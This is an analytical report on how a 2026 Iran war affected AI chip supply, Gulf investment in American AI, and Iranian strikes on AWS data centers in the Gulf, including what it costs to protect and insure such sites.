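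Some chipmakers noticed the shortage. Polar Semiconductor, which has a factory in Minnesota, said one of its three helium suppliers had restricted deliveries, Marketplace reported in November. Polar makes power and sensor chips, not AI processors. Sophia Hayes, a chemist at Washington University in St. Louis, told Marketplace that she hadn't heard of any company shutting down a plant.

### Keeping the power on in Taiwan

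Taiwan generates more than 40 percent of its electricity from natural gas and imports nearly all of that gas as LNG. It could run short of gas much faster than of helium, because before the war it required importers to store only about 11 days' supply. Olson wrote that about a third of Taiwan's fuel came from the Middle East. If a third of its LNG deliveries had stopped and nothing had replaced them, 11 days of storage would have covered the gap for about 33 days. Assuming that tankers already at sea when the war began would have kept deliveries normal for two weeks, Taiwan would have run short around the middle of April.

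On 16 April, TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, told investors that the government had secured enough LNG to last through at least May, and that it was looking for cargoes from other regions and preparing backup sources of power (*Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). TSMC therefore expected no disruption in the near term.

That was a short guarantee for a company that needs electricity around the clock, since even a brief power cut can ruin wafers that have been in production for weeks. But the government appears to have kept finding gas, though probably at a high price, as LNG in East Asia cost more than two and a half times its prewar price by October. TSMC used slightly more of its factories' capacity in the second quarter than in the first, which would have been hard with an unreliable power supply.

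### TSMC's output and Nvidia's sales

Olson's warning of a "months-long wait for chip output to fully recover" assumed that output would fall. An advanced chip takes roughly three months or more to make, so a shortage that began in March might barely have shown up in TSMC's sales before summer. The second- and third-quarter results are therefore the better test of whether output fell.

| Quarter of 2026 | TSMC's revenue | Gross margin | Forecast for 2026 revenue growth, issued with the results |
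|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | $35.9 billion | 66.2% | Above 30% |
| April–June | $40.2 billion | 67.7% | Slightly above 40% |
| July–September | $46.7 billion | 66.4% | About 44% |
| October–December (forecast) | $52.3–54.3 billion | 65–67% | |

The third-quarter margin and the October growth forecast come from Zhang's *台积电法说会* ("TSMC's earnings call"), and the fourth-quarter revenue forecast comes from Nordqvist's (2026) *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. Revenue is an imperfect measure of output because it also rises when TSMC raises prices or when its most expensive chips make up a larger share of sales. But third-quarter revenue also exceeded the top of TSMC's July forecast range, which makes a serious interruption in production very unlikely.

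More expensive helium may have raised TSMC's costs, but not enough to stand out in its profit margins. In April, TSMC warned that the war would probably raise the prices of certain chemicals and gases and might reduce its profitability, though it was too early to say by how much. Its margin then rose by 1.5 percentage points. It fell in the third quarter because TSMC shipped more chips made with a new 2-nanometer process, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026).

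Olson thought Nvidia might be the most exposed company, because chips would be harder to make just as data center construction slowed. Neither had happened by autumn. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October, up 20 percent from the previous quarter and 103 percent from a year earlier. It had also begun shipping Vera Rubin, its new generation of AI systems.

Hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion of that revenue, or 52 percent, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), so Olson was right that Nvidia relied heavily on them. Their purchases had grown by about 70 percent in a year. Sales to Nvidia's other data center customers, such as smaller cloud companies and industrial firms, had nearly tripled to $47.5 billion. These sales gave Nvidia some protection against a cut in hyperscaler orders, but many of the smaller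 companies depend on borrowed money and might cut back at the same time.

Nvidia expected sales of about $130 billion in the following quarter, 12 percent more than the quarter before. Because the quarter has an extra week, sales per week would rise by only about 4 percent. The company's commitments to its suppliers grew much faster, from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months. Nvidia probably would not have committed so much money if it expected its suppliers to run out of materials.

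Nvidia's accounts may call for some caution. AiSeek's *NVIDIA posts record $115.8 billion in revenue* (2026) reported that the US Securities and Exchange Commission was investigating the company's accounting, and that its shares fell about 13 percent after the results. TSMC's figures are separate evidence that the chips were being made.

### Why AI chips were still scarce

Strong demand clearly caused TSMC's chip shortage. Its factories were full and its output was rising, but its customers still wanted more. A lack of helium or electricity would have left machines idle and reduced output. In July its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that the gap between demand and supply was "so big" that the company was working very hard to narrow it.

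Supply was tightest in advanced packaging, the step that joins an AI processor to its memory. Wei said TSMC's lack of spare packaging capacity was limiting its customers' growth. He welcomed a competing packaging technology because it could take some of the work and let TSMC sell more processors. AI agents were adding to the demand because they also need many ordinary processors, which TSMC makes on the same advanced production lines.

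TSMC responded by raising its planned capital expenditure for 2026 from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion. Wendell Huang said the company foresaw no bottlenecks in its expansion. But new factories take years to build, and Wei expected strong demand to last until about 2029 or 2030.

Memory chips were also in short supply, but their prices rose too early for the helium shortage to be the cause. DRAM contract prices had nearly doubled by the first quarter, which included only one month of war. By July, memory makers were so profitable that Wei joked about being jealous of an 86 percent gross margin. A company with that margin keeps $86 of every $100 in sales after production costs, so it could afford to pay much more for helium.

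The war may have eased the shortage of AI chips a little. TSMC said in July that rising component prices and economic uncertainty were hurting demand for consumer devices, and its smartphone revenue had fallen in each of the first two quarters. Phone chips and AI chips share some production lines, so weaker phone sales can free capacity for AI. But expensive memory probably hurt phone sales more than the war did, and the first quarter is usually slow for phones.

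No chipmaker or large customer appears to have publicly blamed the war for delaying an AI chip. A small delay could have gone unreported, and TSMC might have made slightly more chips without the war. But Oxford Economics' *Chip sector has enough helium, for now* (2026) predicted in April that the war posed no immediate threat to chip production, and that prediction held for at least six months.

Stored helium can replace Qatar's exports only temporarily. If chipmakers got a third of their helium from Qatar before the war, replacing it takes about 16 million cubic meters a year. In June, the caverns held enough to do that for about three years if only chipmakers used it. But other users were drawing on the same stocks, and suppliers had few ways to refill them because Qatar's exports were still restricted in the autumn.

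## Would Gulf investors withdraw their money?

Gulf state funds kept investing in the United States after the war began, and only Qatar's clearly slowed down. Olson worried about $2 trillion of Middle Eastern pledges to AI, but that figure appears to cover all deals between the United States and the Gulf, including those for airliners and weapons. Gulf funds have put far less than that into AI. Their money matters most to the AI laboratories, which Olson expected to be the safest companies.

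### Where the $2 trillion came from

The $2 trillion figure probably dates from President Trump's tour of the Gulf in May 2025. On the last stop, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025) added $200 billion of deals with the UAE to $600 billion with Saudi Arabia and $1.2 trillion with Qatar. The White House described the total as investment agreements with Middle Eastern nations, not as money for AI.

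Some of the total was not Gulf investment. Saudi Arabia's share included nearly $142 billion of American weapons, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic $600 Billion Investment Commitment* (2025). Qatar's included a $96 billion order for Boeing aircraft. The largest number on the White House's list for the UAE, $181 billion, was the White House's estimate of how much a cloud computing program involving Amazon would add to the UAE's economy by 2033.

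Joseph Farsakh of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gave a higher figure in *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*. He wrote that Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE had committed roughly $2.5 trillion to "U.S.-linked technology investments," but named no source. Pasquali (2025) reported in *The multi-trillion dollar deals agreed on Trump's trip* that the White House valued all the deals from Trump's tour at nearly $2.5 trillion. Farsakh and Olson both seem to have treated a total for the whole economy as technology money.

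The AI part is hard to add up because the announcements mix investment with trade, but the deals that the White House and Pasquali itemized give an idea of its size:

| Country | Headline pledge | Time span | AI and computing in the itemized deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | $600 billion | Not stated | $20 billion from the Saudi company DataVolt for US data centers and energy; an $80 billion technology package split between the two countries |
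| UAE | $1.4 trillion, announced in March 2025 | Ten years | A promise to fund US data centers to match those in the UAE |
| Qatar | $1.2 trillion of "economic exchange" | Ten years for a $500 billion plan by its state fund | $1 billion for quantum computing |

So at most $100 billion of Saudi Arabia's $600 billion was for AI, and several of the companies behind the $80 billion package were American.

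The UAE's promise could be worth more. It committed to "invest in, build, or finance" American data centers at least as large and powerful as its own. If it completes the planned 5-gigawatt project in Abu Dhabi, it would have to support 5 gigawatts in the United States. That would cost about $235 billion at Foxconn's estimate of $47 billion per gigawatt, though the UAE would not have to pay all of it. If it builds only the first gigawatt at home, the matching American data centers would cost $47 billion. If the war delays construction in Abu Dhabi, the UAE could therefore invest less in the United States without breaking its promise.

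### From pledge to payment

A pledge only announces an intention. Signed agreements name the parties and usually a sum, but many are memorandums that either side can drop. Even a binding contract may spread payments over years and make them depend on permits or construction.

Saudi Arabia's $600 billion pledge shows how much can be lost between these steps. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman spoke of investing "up to" that amount, with more than $300 billion in agreements signed during Trump's visit, according to The Washington Times (2025). He wanted to reach $1 trillion. Some of the agreements were provisional, including 34 interim deals by the oil company Saudi Aramco worth more than $90 billion. Yet all Saudi direct investment in the United States totaled only $9.5 billion in 2023, compared with $35 billion for the UAE. Direct investment means owning businesses or large stakes in them,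 so these figures exclude bonds and small shareholdings. In November 2025, with most of the original pledge still to come, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Solidifies Economic and Defense Partnership* (2025) announced a major expansion of the partnership.

The other two pledges look no more realistic. The UAE's comes to $140 billion a year, but the seven main Gulf funds together invested $126 billion worldwide in 2025, a record, according to Gulf News' *Sovereign wealth funds pour $66 billion into AI*. Qatar's $1.2 trillion is about six times the size of its economy, according to Semafor's *Qatar commits more than $200 billion in US investment* (2025). Much of the $2 trillion was therefore unlikely to arrive even in peacetime, so a shortfall would not necessarily be due to the war.

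Gulf News also reported the funds' 2025 spending on AI and digitalization. Abu Dhabi's Mubadala invested $12.9 billion, the Kuwait Investment Authority $6 billion and the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) $4 billion. At that rate, the three would need 87 years to spend $2 trillion. Other Gulf investors would add to that spending, but reaching $2 trillion in a decade would take $200 billion a year, far more than the main funds invest across all sectors.

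### What the Gulf owns in American AI

Abu Dhabi's MGX holds the widest set of stakes. It helped found Stargate, a $500 billion venture, and joined funding rounds for OpenAI and xAI in 2025, according to Patterson's *Disappearing Gulf Capital*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations. *War in the Middle East & Rising Interest Rates Threaten the Funding* (Weber, Sriram and colleagues, 2026) reported that MGX also had a large position in Anthropic by September 2026. The QIA owns part of Anthropic too, and has a $20 billion data center partnership with the Canadian investment company Brookfield, which has confirmed that the partnership will go ahead.

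Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) spends less on American AI than its size would suggest. Its most prominent American technology deal of 2025 was the purchase of Electronic Arts, a video game company, for nearly $29 billion. The fund's AI company, Humain, is mainly a customer of American companies, so they would lose sales rather than shareholders if Saudi money ran short. In May 2025 Humain agreed on a $10 billion deal with the chip designer AMD and a joint investment of more than $5 billion with Amazon, both for projects in Saudi Arabia. Nvidia was to supply Humain with up to 600,000 chips.

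Few figures are available for individual stakes, because AI laboratories usually announce the total they raised and not how much each investor paid. Weber and colleagues quote one broad estimate by Jack Selby, who runs the family office of the investor Peter Thiel. Selby said in the spring that Middle Eastern money made up 25 percent of all capital going into AI, a figure Weber and colleagues describe as the high end of such estimates.

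The 25 percent figure is certainly too high if "all the capital" includes what hyperscalers spend. Gulf funds invested $53.9 billion worldwide in the first half of 2026, almost half of it in the United States, according to Semafor's *Gulf sovereign funds on track for record year* (2026). That is at most $27 billion for American assets of every kind, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were planning to spend an average of about $325 billion every six months. But 25 percent might be roughly right for money raised by private AI companies, especially since Gulf funds also invest in them indirectly through venture capital firms.

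### Are the laboratories really insulated?

These stakes complicate Olson's argument, because the laboratories rely on outside investors far more than Microsoft or Alphabet does. If Gulf investment stopped, the laboratories would probably be affected first.

Once a Gulf fund has bought new shares from an AI laboratory, the laboratory keeps the cash, and the fund can only sell its shares to somebody else. But the laboratory could lose the fund's contribution to its next funding round. Suppose it wants to raise $30 billion and had expected 10 percent to come from the Gulf. Without that money, its other investors would have to put in 11 percent more than planned. If the Gulf's share had been 25 percent, they would have to put in a third more.

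A laboratory whose revenue was growing as fast as Anthropic's could probably raise that money, perhaps by selling shares at a lower price or by going public. A laboratory with weaker sales and the same need for cash might have to scale back its plans.

In the spring, Patterson was less confident that anyone could replace Gulf money. Japan, Norway and Singapore also have large pools of state money, but they either invest it differently or have less of it. She expected hyperscalers to borrow more as a result, which might make their shareholders nervous. Her prediction about borrowing is less convincing, because her examples of direct Gulf investment in AI were funding rounds for laboratories and Stargate, not investments in Amazon or Microsoft.

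There may also be more private money available than she allowed for. Stan (2026) reports in *AI's real bottleneck is no longer chips. It's capital and consent* that by August Nvidia had brought in the investment firms Apollo, BlackRock and KKR for a $500 billion financing effort. That is nearly four times what Gulf funds invest in a year, but it is a target, and much of it would presumably be debt. NYU DRI's *The AI Race Beyond Chips* argues that large AI projects need somebody willing to carry the risks of construction delays and outdated equipment until the work is finished. A state fund that can wait twenty years for a return is well suited to that, unlike a lender that expects interest every quarter.

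### What the war did to each country's income

Higher oil prices offset some of the lost exports. The IMF expected oil to average $96 a barrel in 2026, up from about $73 just before the war. At that price, a country had to sell about three quarters of its former volume to earn as much as before. If it sold half, its oil income would fall by about a third.

Governments also faced new costs. In April the research company Rystad Energy estimated that repairing the region's energy infrastructure would cost more than $25 billion, Patterson reported, and defense spending was rising. Gulf officials put tourism losses at up to $32 billion, according to Semafor.

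**Saudi Arabia** switched its crude exports to the Red Sea at the start of the war, according to *The Iran War and the Gulf's Clean Energy Ambitions*, published by the Arab Gulf States Institute (AGSI). That limited the economic damage, but the kingdom's budget deficit still grew. In April the governor of the PIF, the Saudi state fund, said it would cut the international share of its investments from 30 to 20 percent. On assets of $925 billion, this would eventually mean about $90 billion less invested abroad.

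The war may have reinforced that decision but probably did not cause it. Patterson noted that the PIF had launched its new strategy in late 2025 and thought the change looked structural. AI is not among the strategy's six priority areas, which include tourism, manufacturing and the new city of Neom. But Saudi Arabia kept funding Humain while it cut spending on Neom and golf, and in September it pledged another $15 billion for AI at home. It may struggle to pay for all this, since Stan reported that Saudi banks cannot finance the kingdom's planned AI projects. American laboratories may therefore get little new Saudi money.

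**The UAE** was in a better position. It could export crude from Fujairah, outside the strait, and by spring the war had reduced its budget surplus but not eliminated it. But Iran attacked it more fiercely than it attacked Saudi Arabia, Qatar or Kuwait, according to Farsakh, who links this to the UAE's close ties with Israel. The UAE's newest state fund, L'imad, plans to spend billions on ports outside the strait. But AGSI's *The Domestic Considerations of Gulf Sovereign Wealth Funds* explains that the largest, the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority (ADIA), keeps almost none of its $1.1 trillion at home, so a sudden shift to domestic investment would be a major change.

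Qatar was in the worst position, with its LNG trapped behind the strait and some of its plants damaged. Hancock (2026), in *The U.S. and Europe feared the Iran conflict would curtail the Gulf's*, reported that the QIA was the only one of the five biggest Gulf spenders to slow down from March to May, investing about $2 billion less per quarter. Weber and colleagues also found in September that only Qatar had pulled back. But Warner and Martin (2026), in *Qatar's wealth fund keeps spending as war slashes government revenue*, reported in October that the QIA was still investing.

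**Kuwait** was just as cut off. Trump's tour did not include Kuwait, so the $2 trillion includes nothing from it, but Kuwait put more into AI and digitalization in 2025 than Qatar did. If its fund quietly pulled back, AI companies could lose more real money than if a far larger Qatari pledge collapsed.

Even Qatar's fund could keep buying because a sovereign wealth fund does not depend on current oil sales. The Gulf's funds hold about $5.7 trillion, according to Hancock. They can sell shares or bonds to pay for new investments, and they earn income on what they keep. But a government with a deficit might start taking money out. The fund would then first sell assets with ready buyers, such as US government bonds, because shares in a private laboratory can take months to sell. A cash shortage might therefore stop new AI investments without forcing the funds to sell their existing stakes. Some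 Gulf governments were reportedly discussing emergency supplies of dollars with the US Treasury in the spring, so a shortage was plausible.

### What the funds did after February

The five biggest spenders invested almost $26 billion between March and May. Global SWF, a firm that tracks state investors, said their average pace was faster than in the five years before the war. Money kept flowing to American companies, and only ADIA and the PIF preferred China and other emerging markets, The National (2026) reported. The PIF put $6.1 billion into emerging markets and $2.43 billion into developed ones, while ADIA put $3.32 billion into emerging markets and $1.58 billion into developed ones.

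In the first half of the year as a whole, Gulf funds completed 108 deals worth $53.9 billion, the highest total value ever for a half-year. Semafor took this as a sign that the United States remained their main destination despite the war, and mentioned their part in funding rounds for Anthropic and xAI. But the half-year included two months of peace, and the xAI round came before the company merged with SpaceX in February, so that round cannot show how the funds behaved once the fighting started.

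Mubadala's spending is better evidence. *Gulf SWFs on track for major investments despite war* (Martin, 2026) reports that the fund had invested $15.2 billion by the end of June and $26.2 billion by early October. It therefore invested about $11 billion in three months, well above its average of $7.6 billion a quarter in the first half, even though the ceasefire had collapsed on 8 July. Camilla Languille, who runs its private equity investments, had said that "the strategy does not change", according to Bloomberg's *Iran War Tests Wall Street Firms' Addiction to Mideast Money* (2026). She was speaking to people who wanted investment from the fund, but its later spending supports her claim.

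Martin also reported a forecast that Gulf funds would invest $136 billion in 2026, their second-highest total. To reach it, they would need to invest about $82 billion in the second half of the year. Their investment in AI could still be mediocre, because much of that money may go elsewhere. L'imad, the PIF and the QIA were planning to put roughly $24 billion, more than a quarter of the $82 billion, into Paramount Skydance's takeover of Warner Bros. Discovery.

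In April, Saudi Arabia withdrew a $200 million gift to the Metropolitan Opera in New York and said it would stop funding the LIV golf league. Those commitments are easier to give up than a stake in a fast-growing AI laboratory. No Gulf fund seems to have publicly canceled an investment in an American AI company because of the war, although a fund that declined to join a funding round would have no reason to announce it.

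### More autonomy, tighter terms and Chinese offers

Farsakh argued that the war had given Gulf governments a reason to keep more distance from Washington. They had expected their alliance with the United States to protect them, but Iran attacked them in a war they had not started. He expected them to seek "greater strategic autonomy" in their foreign policy, much as Qatar and Kuwait already had, but thought this was unlikely to redirect their technology investment. They still wanted to build industries that do not depend on oil, and American companies were still useful partners.

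He was not entirely consistent, since elsewhere in the same article he wrote that when Gulf governments question whether American partnerships are worth the danger, their capital "slows or redirects." The investment figures so far fit his calmer prediction better. Qatar's investment has slowed, but its loss of income explains that well enough.

Patterson and Thakker reached a similar conclusion with later evidence. In an 8 December article for the Council on Foreign Relations, they found that Gulf capital was still funding the American AI buildout, but on tighter terms, and that China was offering cheaper alternatives. This is milder than Patterson had feared in the spring, when she saw early signs of a modest retreat from overseas investments.

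An investor can tighten its terms by paying less per share or by asking a company to build something in the investor's own country. A lower price need not do much harm. A laboratory that raises $10 billion at a valuation of $450 billion instead of $500 billion gives up about 2.2 percent of the company instead of 2 percent. A demand for data centers in the Gulf could do more harm, because the laboratory would then depend on computers within range of Iranian missiles.

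China's offers give Gulf governments bargaining power. Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent have spent nearly a decade building data centers and telecom networks in the region, according to The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026). Washington has used access to advanced chips to draw Gulf companies toward American suppliers, but this works less well against cheap Chinese models that anyone can download. The Strategist's *Trump brings AI, not democracy, to the Middle East* reported that Aramco's data centers in Dammam already use models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

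Using a Chinese model is a different decision from investing in China, however, and Gulf governments have willingly mixed suppliers. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* describes how the UAE accepted American conditions on G42's technology partnerships while also investing in the French laboratory Mistral and experimenting with models derived from Alibaba's. China received 17 percent of Gulf funds' investment in the first half of 2026, or about $9 billion, far less than the United States received. Abu Dhabi can own part of Anthropic and run Chinese software in its ministries, unless the American or Chinese government makes it choose.

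## Can AI data centers still be built in the Gulf?

Companies are still building AI data centers in the Gulf, although Iranian attacks have disabled much of Amazon's cloud service there. In early December the Emirati company G42 announced that its subsidiary Khazna had finished the first two buildings of the planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. But the war will probably change where the rest of that campus is built, and it has made data centers in the Gulf more expensive to protect and insure.

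### What the Gulf offered

Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, set out the case for building AI data centers in the Gulf. In *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (2026), he described the region's energy as the cheapest and most abundant on the planet.

Cheap electricity adds only modestly to the Gulf's appeal, because power is a small part of a data center's total cost. If a 1-gigawatt site in the Gulf paid half as much for power as an American one, it would save about $295 million a year, or 3.5 percent of its costs.

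Getting the power quickly probably matters more. American developers can wait years for a grid connection, while a Gulf government can provide the land, approve the project and order the power stations itself. Even so, the full Abu Dhabi campus could use the equivalent of a quarter of the UAE's current electricity demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

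State money was another attraction. Soliman put the cost of a gigawatt of AI computing at $30 billion to $50 billion and noted that Gulf governments often provide the capital for projects that American hyperscalers will use. The hyperscalers then risk much less of their own money.

Soliman also argued that the Gulf is well placed to serve South Asia and East Africa. A signal takes 25 to 40 milliseconds to travel from the Gulf to users in South Asia and back, compared with 150 to 200 milliseconds from the US East Coast. The shorter delay helps with voice calls and payments. But a chatbot may take several seconds to write an answer, and an agent can work for an hour, so a delay of 200 milliseconds would rarely matter to their users. A data center in India would also be closer to Indian users than one in Abu Dhabi.

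AI data centers in the Gulf needed advanced chips, which companies could sell there only with Washington's permission. In May 2025 the US and the UAE agreed on a technology partnership and unveiled the Abu Dhabi campus, which the US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) described as the largest of its kind outside the United States. In November 2025 the US government approved the sale of 70,000 advanced Nvidia chips to the UAE and Saudi Arabia.

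If each of those 70,000 chips drew as much power as Nvidia's B300, about 3.5 kilowatts including servers and cooling, together they would need about 245 megawatts. They would roughly fill the first two buildings in Abu Dhabi, but only if Saudi Arabia got very few of them. The gigawatt of capacity that OpenAI and its partners planned there would take about 285,000 chips.

Olson doubted the future of the November deal. However, the Trump administration relaxed its export rules for the UAE this year, according to Bloomberg reporting in the Saudi newspaper *Al-Eqtisadiah*. Some companies, including G42, can now buy advanced chips without asking Washington each time. It is unclear how many of the original 70,000 chips have arrived.

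When the war began, most of the big American technology companies had plans in the region. *Trump's Middle East AI data center push under threat from Iran conflict* (Liang, 2026) lists planned investments of $15.2 billion by Microsoft in the UAE and $5.3 billion by Amazon in Saudi Arabia, and a $10 billion venture between Google Cloud and Saudi Arabia's state fund. Soliman estimated that the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar were together planning 8 to 10 gigawatts.

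### How the strikes disabled Amazon's cloud

Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), groups its data centers into regions, such as Bahrain or the UAE. Each region contains several availability zones, which are separate sites that can back each other up. A bank that stores its data in two zones should be able to keep operating if one catches fire.

This works well when failures are independent. If each zone had a 1 percent chance of failing in a given month, the chance of two particular zones failing in the same month would be 1 in 10,000. But an attacker can choose to hit several zones at once.

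Before dawn on 1 March, Iranian drones hit two AWS data centers in the UAE. Another drone landed near a third, in Bahrain, and damaged it, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). The strikes cut power and started fires, and the water used to put them out did further damage. CRN's *Drone Strikes Hit AWS Data Centers 'Due To' Middle East Conflict* cited a report that water was more than an inch deep in one building and that over a dozen server racks stopped working.

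The UAE region lost two of its three zones, so keeping copies in two zones no longer provided reliable protection. Computing, storage and database services failed. According to *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026), the outages affected Emirates NBD, First Abu Dhabi Bank and Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, as well as payment companies and the ride-hailing and food delivery app Careem.

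Amazon warned that recovery would take a long time. By 3 March it was telling customers to move their work out of the Middle East, restore their systems from backups in other regions and redirect their users' traffic. It suggested moving to the United States, Europe or the Asia-Pacific region.

Some customers could not follow that advice. Laws often require governments, banks and hospitals to keep their data inside their own country, so they had to wait for the local sites to recover. Christian thought governments might eventually change these laws to allow backups abroad.

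Iran attacked Amazon again one day after its Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) had threatened Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Apple, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*. On 21 July the IRGC said it had destroyed Amazon's main Bahrain site with cruise missiles. Satellite images later showed damage to two Amazon data centers in Zallaq and Askar, Bahrain, according to OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show*.

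The July attack may have made little immediate difference to customers. BTW Media's *IRGC claims cruise missiles destroyed AWS Bahrain infrastructure* reported that the Bahrain region was already down and that Amazon's status page showed no new disruption.

On 15 September, more than six months after the first strikes, Amazon told customers that it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones, so customers with no other copy had lost their data. According to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026), Amazon said the damage in Bahrain covered several zones and exceeded what its services could withstand.

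Amazon said most customers had restarted elsewhere, using backups or data they could still reach. It was still trying to recover other services in the UAE. It was also replacing the damaged equipment and promised news "in the coming months," according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). Amazon could easily bear the loss itself, since AWS took in a record $42.2 billion in the second quarter.

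### Why Iran attacked data centers

In Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026), Muhammad Saad blamed decisions made in Washington and the Gulf for making the data centers targets. He argued that the United States had turned chip exports into a loyalty test. To get American chips, G42 and the Saudi company Humain had to give up Huawei equipment and other Chinese technology. The US military then used American AI and cloud services in the war, so Iran came to see the data centers as military targets.

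Iran's statements support this. The IRGC said it had attacked Amazon because the company supported the US military. It also published a list of 29 technology targets in the region, and G42 was one of only two non-American companies on it.

The evidence that these particular buildings were used for military work is much weaker. Saad cited reports that the US military had used Anthropic's Claude, which runs on AWS, to assess intelligence and identify targets. But AWS has data centers in many countries, and the military could have run Claude in any of them. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reported that the military used AWS for an unclassified version of Claude and had not disclosed whether the strikes affected its operations.

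Iran also attacked places that had nothing to do with American AI, including Qatar's gas plants, so a data center full of Huawei equipment might not have been safe either. Iran gave a different reason for the July strike, calling it a response to the American bombing of a nuclear plant under construction at Darkhovin, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles*. Iran may have struck the data center because it was a convenient target for retaliation as well as a military target.

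Soliman argued that Iran meant its strikes to make investors question whether the Gulf was stable enough to invest in, and that the strikes failed because the region's capital, energy and location had not changed. Gulf officials told him they would not slow down. In early May the UAE's ambassador to Washington, Yousef al-Otaiba, said his country was "doubling down" on American technology.

Construction since then supports Soliman's view of Gulf governments. It is less clear that American companies felt the same way. Soliman wrote that they had been largely silent and that some were waiting to see what happened. In September, an adviser to data center operators told Bloomberg that local investors remained committed but international ones were divided.

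Soliman compared the Gulf to Taiwan, which built the world's leading chip industry under the threat of a Chinese invasion. But China has not bombed Taiwan's chip factories, and their customers have few other suppliers. By contrast, a company that wants an AI data center can build it in Texas, Norway or India.

He also cited Gulf air defenses to argue that data centers can be protected. By 6 May, Iran had fired 2,201 ballistic missiles and 5,208 drones, and 150 of the missiles and 253 of the drones had hit something. About 93 percent of the missiles and 95 percent of the drones therefore did no direct damage.

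Stopping 95 percent of drones is a good rate for a country but may be too low to protect a single building. If Iran sent 20 drones at one data center and each had a 5 percent chance of getting through, the chance of at least one hit would be 64 percent. Defenses that stopped 99 percent would reduce that chance to 18 percent. These calculations assume that each drone's chance of getting through is independent of the others', which is unlikely in a coordinated attack, but they show why a large site might need its own defenses.

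Saad and Soliman could both be right about Iran's motives. Iran could have chosen Amazon because of the company's military work and also hoped to frighten investors. Saad and Soliman differ more over what would make the sites safer. If Saad is right, it would help to keep military work out of commercial data centers and to build them far from American bases. Soliman put more weight on air defenses, stronger buildings and spreading the computers over several places, although he also saw a role for diplomacy.

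### How the Abu Dhabi campus may change

In April, Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, the first gigawatt of the Abu Dhabi campus. The video included a map, purportedly of the site, with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the site was near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran had targeted during the war.

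Reuters reported on 11 September that the UAE was revising its AI data center plan after Iranian attacks (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). The original plan put all 5 gigawatts of capacity on a single 10-square-mile campus. Four sources said the project would now probably become a network of data centers across the country. Officials were also considering air defenses and putting some facilities underground.

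The most sensitive computers, such as those holding military data, might go inside mountains. Most of the UAE is flat desert, but Ras Al Khaimah in the north and Fujairah in the east have mountains. Three sources said the redesign also included interceptors and equipment to jam drones, and another source expected blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling.

Two sources expected the first phase, which Iran has threatened by name, to continue at its existing site near the air base with some added protection. Moving it would mean abandoning nearly finished buildings.

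G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned and the details were under "continuous review" to meet security standards. This was consistent with the report, because the first phase could stay on schedule while officials redesigned the rest. OpenAI also said it was making good progress. Reuters could not establish how close the UAE was to a final plan or how much the changes would affect costs and timing.

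OpenAI's wider plans add some uncertainty. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI has scaled back other Stargate sites abroad and dropped the Stargate name from newer projects. The first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus reportedly no longer carries the name either. Bloomberg does not link these decisions to the war.

### What protection and insurance might cost

Few public figures exist on what it costs to protect an AI data center from missiles, but the $30 billion price of Stargate UAE is a starting point for an estimate. Most of that money probably goes on chips and servers, which cost the same in a bunker as in an ordinary building. Stronger walls would therefore raise the total cost by a smaller percentage than they raise the cost of the building.

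A building of this size costs roughly $10 billion in the United States. If hardening added 20 percent, or $2 billion, the site's annual costs would rise by about $260 million, or 3 percent, based on Epoch AI's figures.

**Insurance** could cost at least as much. Ordinary property policies usually exclude war, so owners have to buy separate cover at privately negotiated prices. For a $30 billion site, each percentage point on the annual rate would add $300 million a year, slightly more than the site would save by paying half the American price for electricity. At a rate of 1 percent, insurance and the extra hardening would together cost about $560 million a year, nearly as much as an American site's electricity bill.

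An owner would also need insurance against lost income. On the same figures, a 200-megawatt data center has to earn about $1.7 billion a year to cover its costs. If a strike closed it for six months, as happened to Amazon's sites, it would lose about $850 million of that income even if most of its chips survived.

Gulf governments could pay some of these costs themselves. A state that owns a data center can choose to go without insurance and bear the risk itself, and it already pays for national air defense. Private developers with bank loans usually have to buy insurance because their lenders require it.

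Spreading the computers across several sites limits the damage from one successful attack. If the UAE replaced a 1-gigawatt site with five 200-megawatt sites, the most it could lose at one site would fall from $30 billion to about $6 billion. But it would have five sites to defend. If air defenses cost $500 million per site, the total would rise from $500 million to $2.5 billion, or from about 2 percent of the project's cost to 8 percent. Each site would also need its own grid connection, staff and spare equipment.

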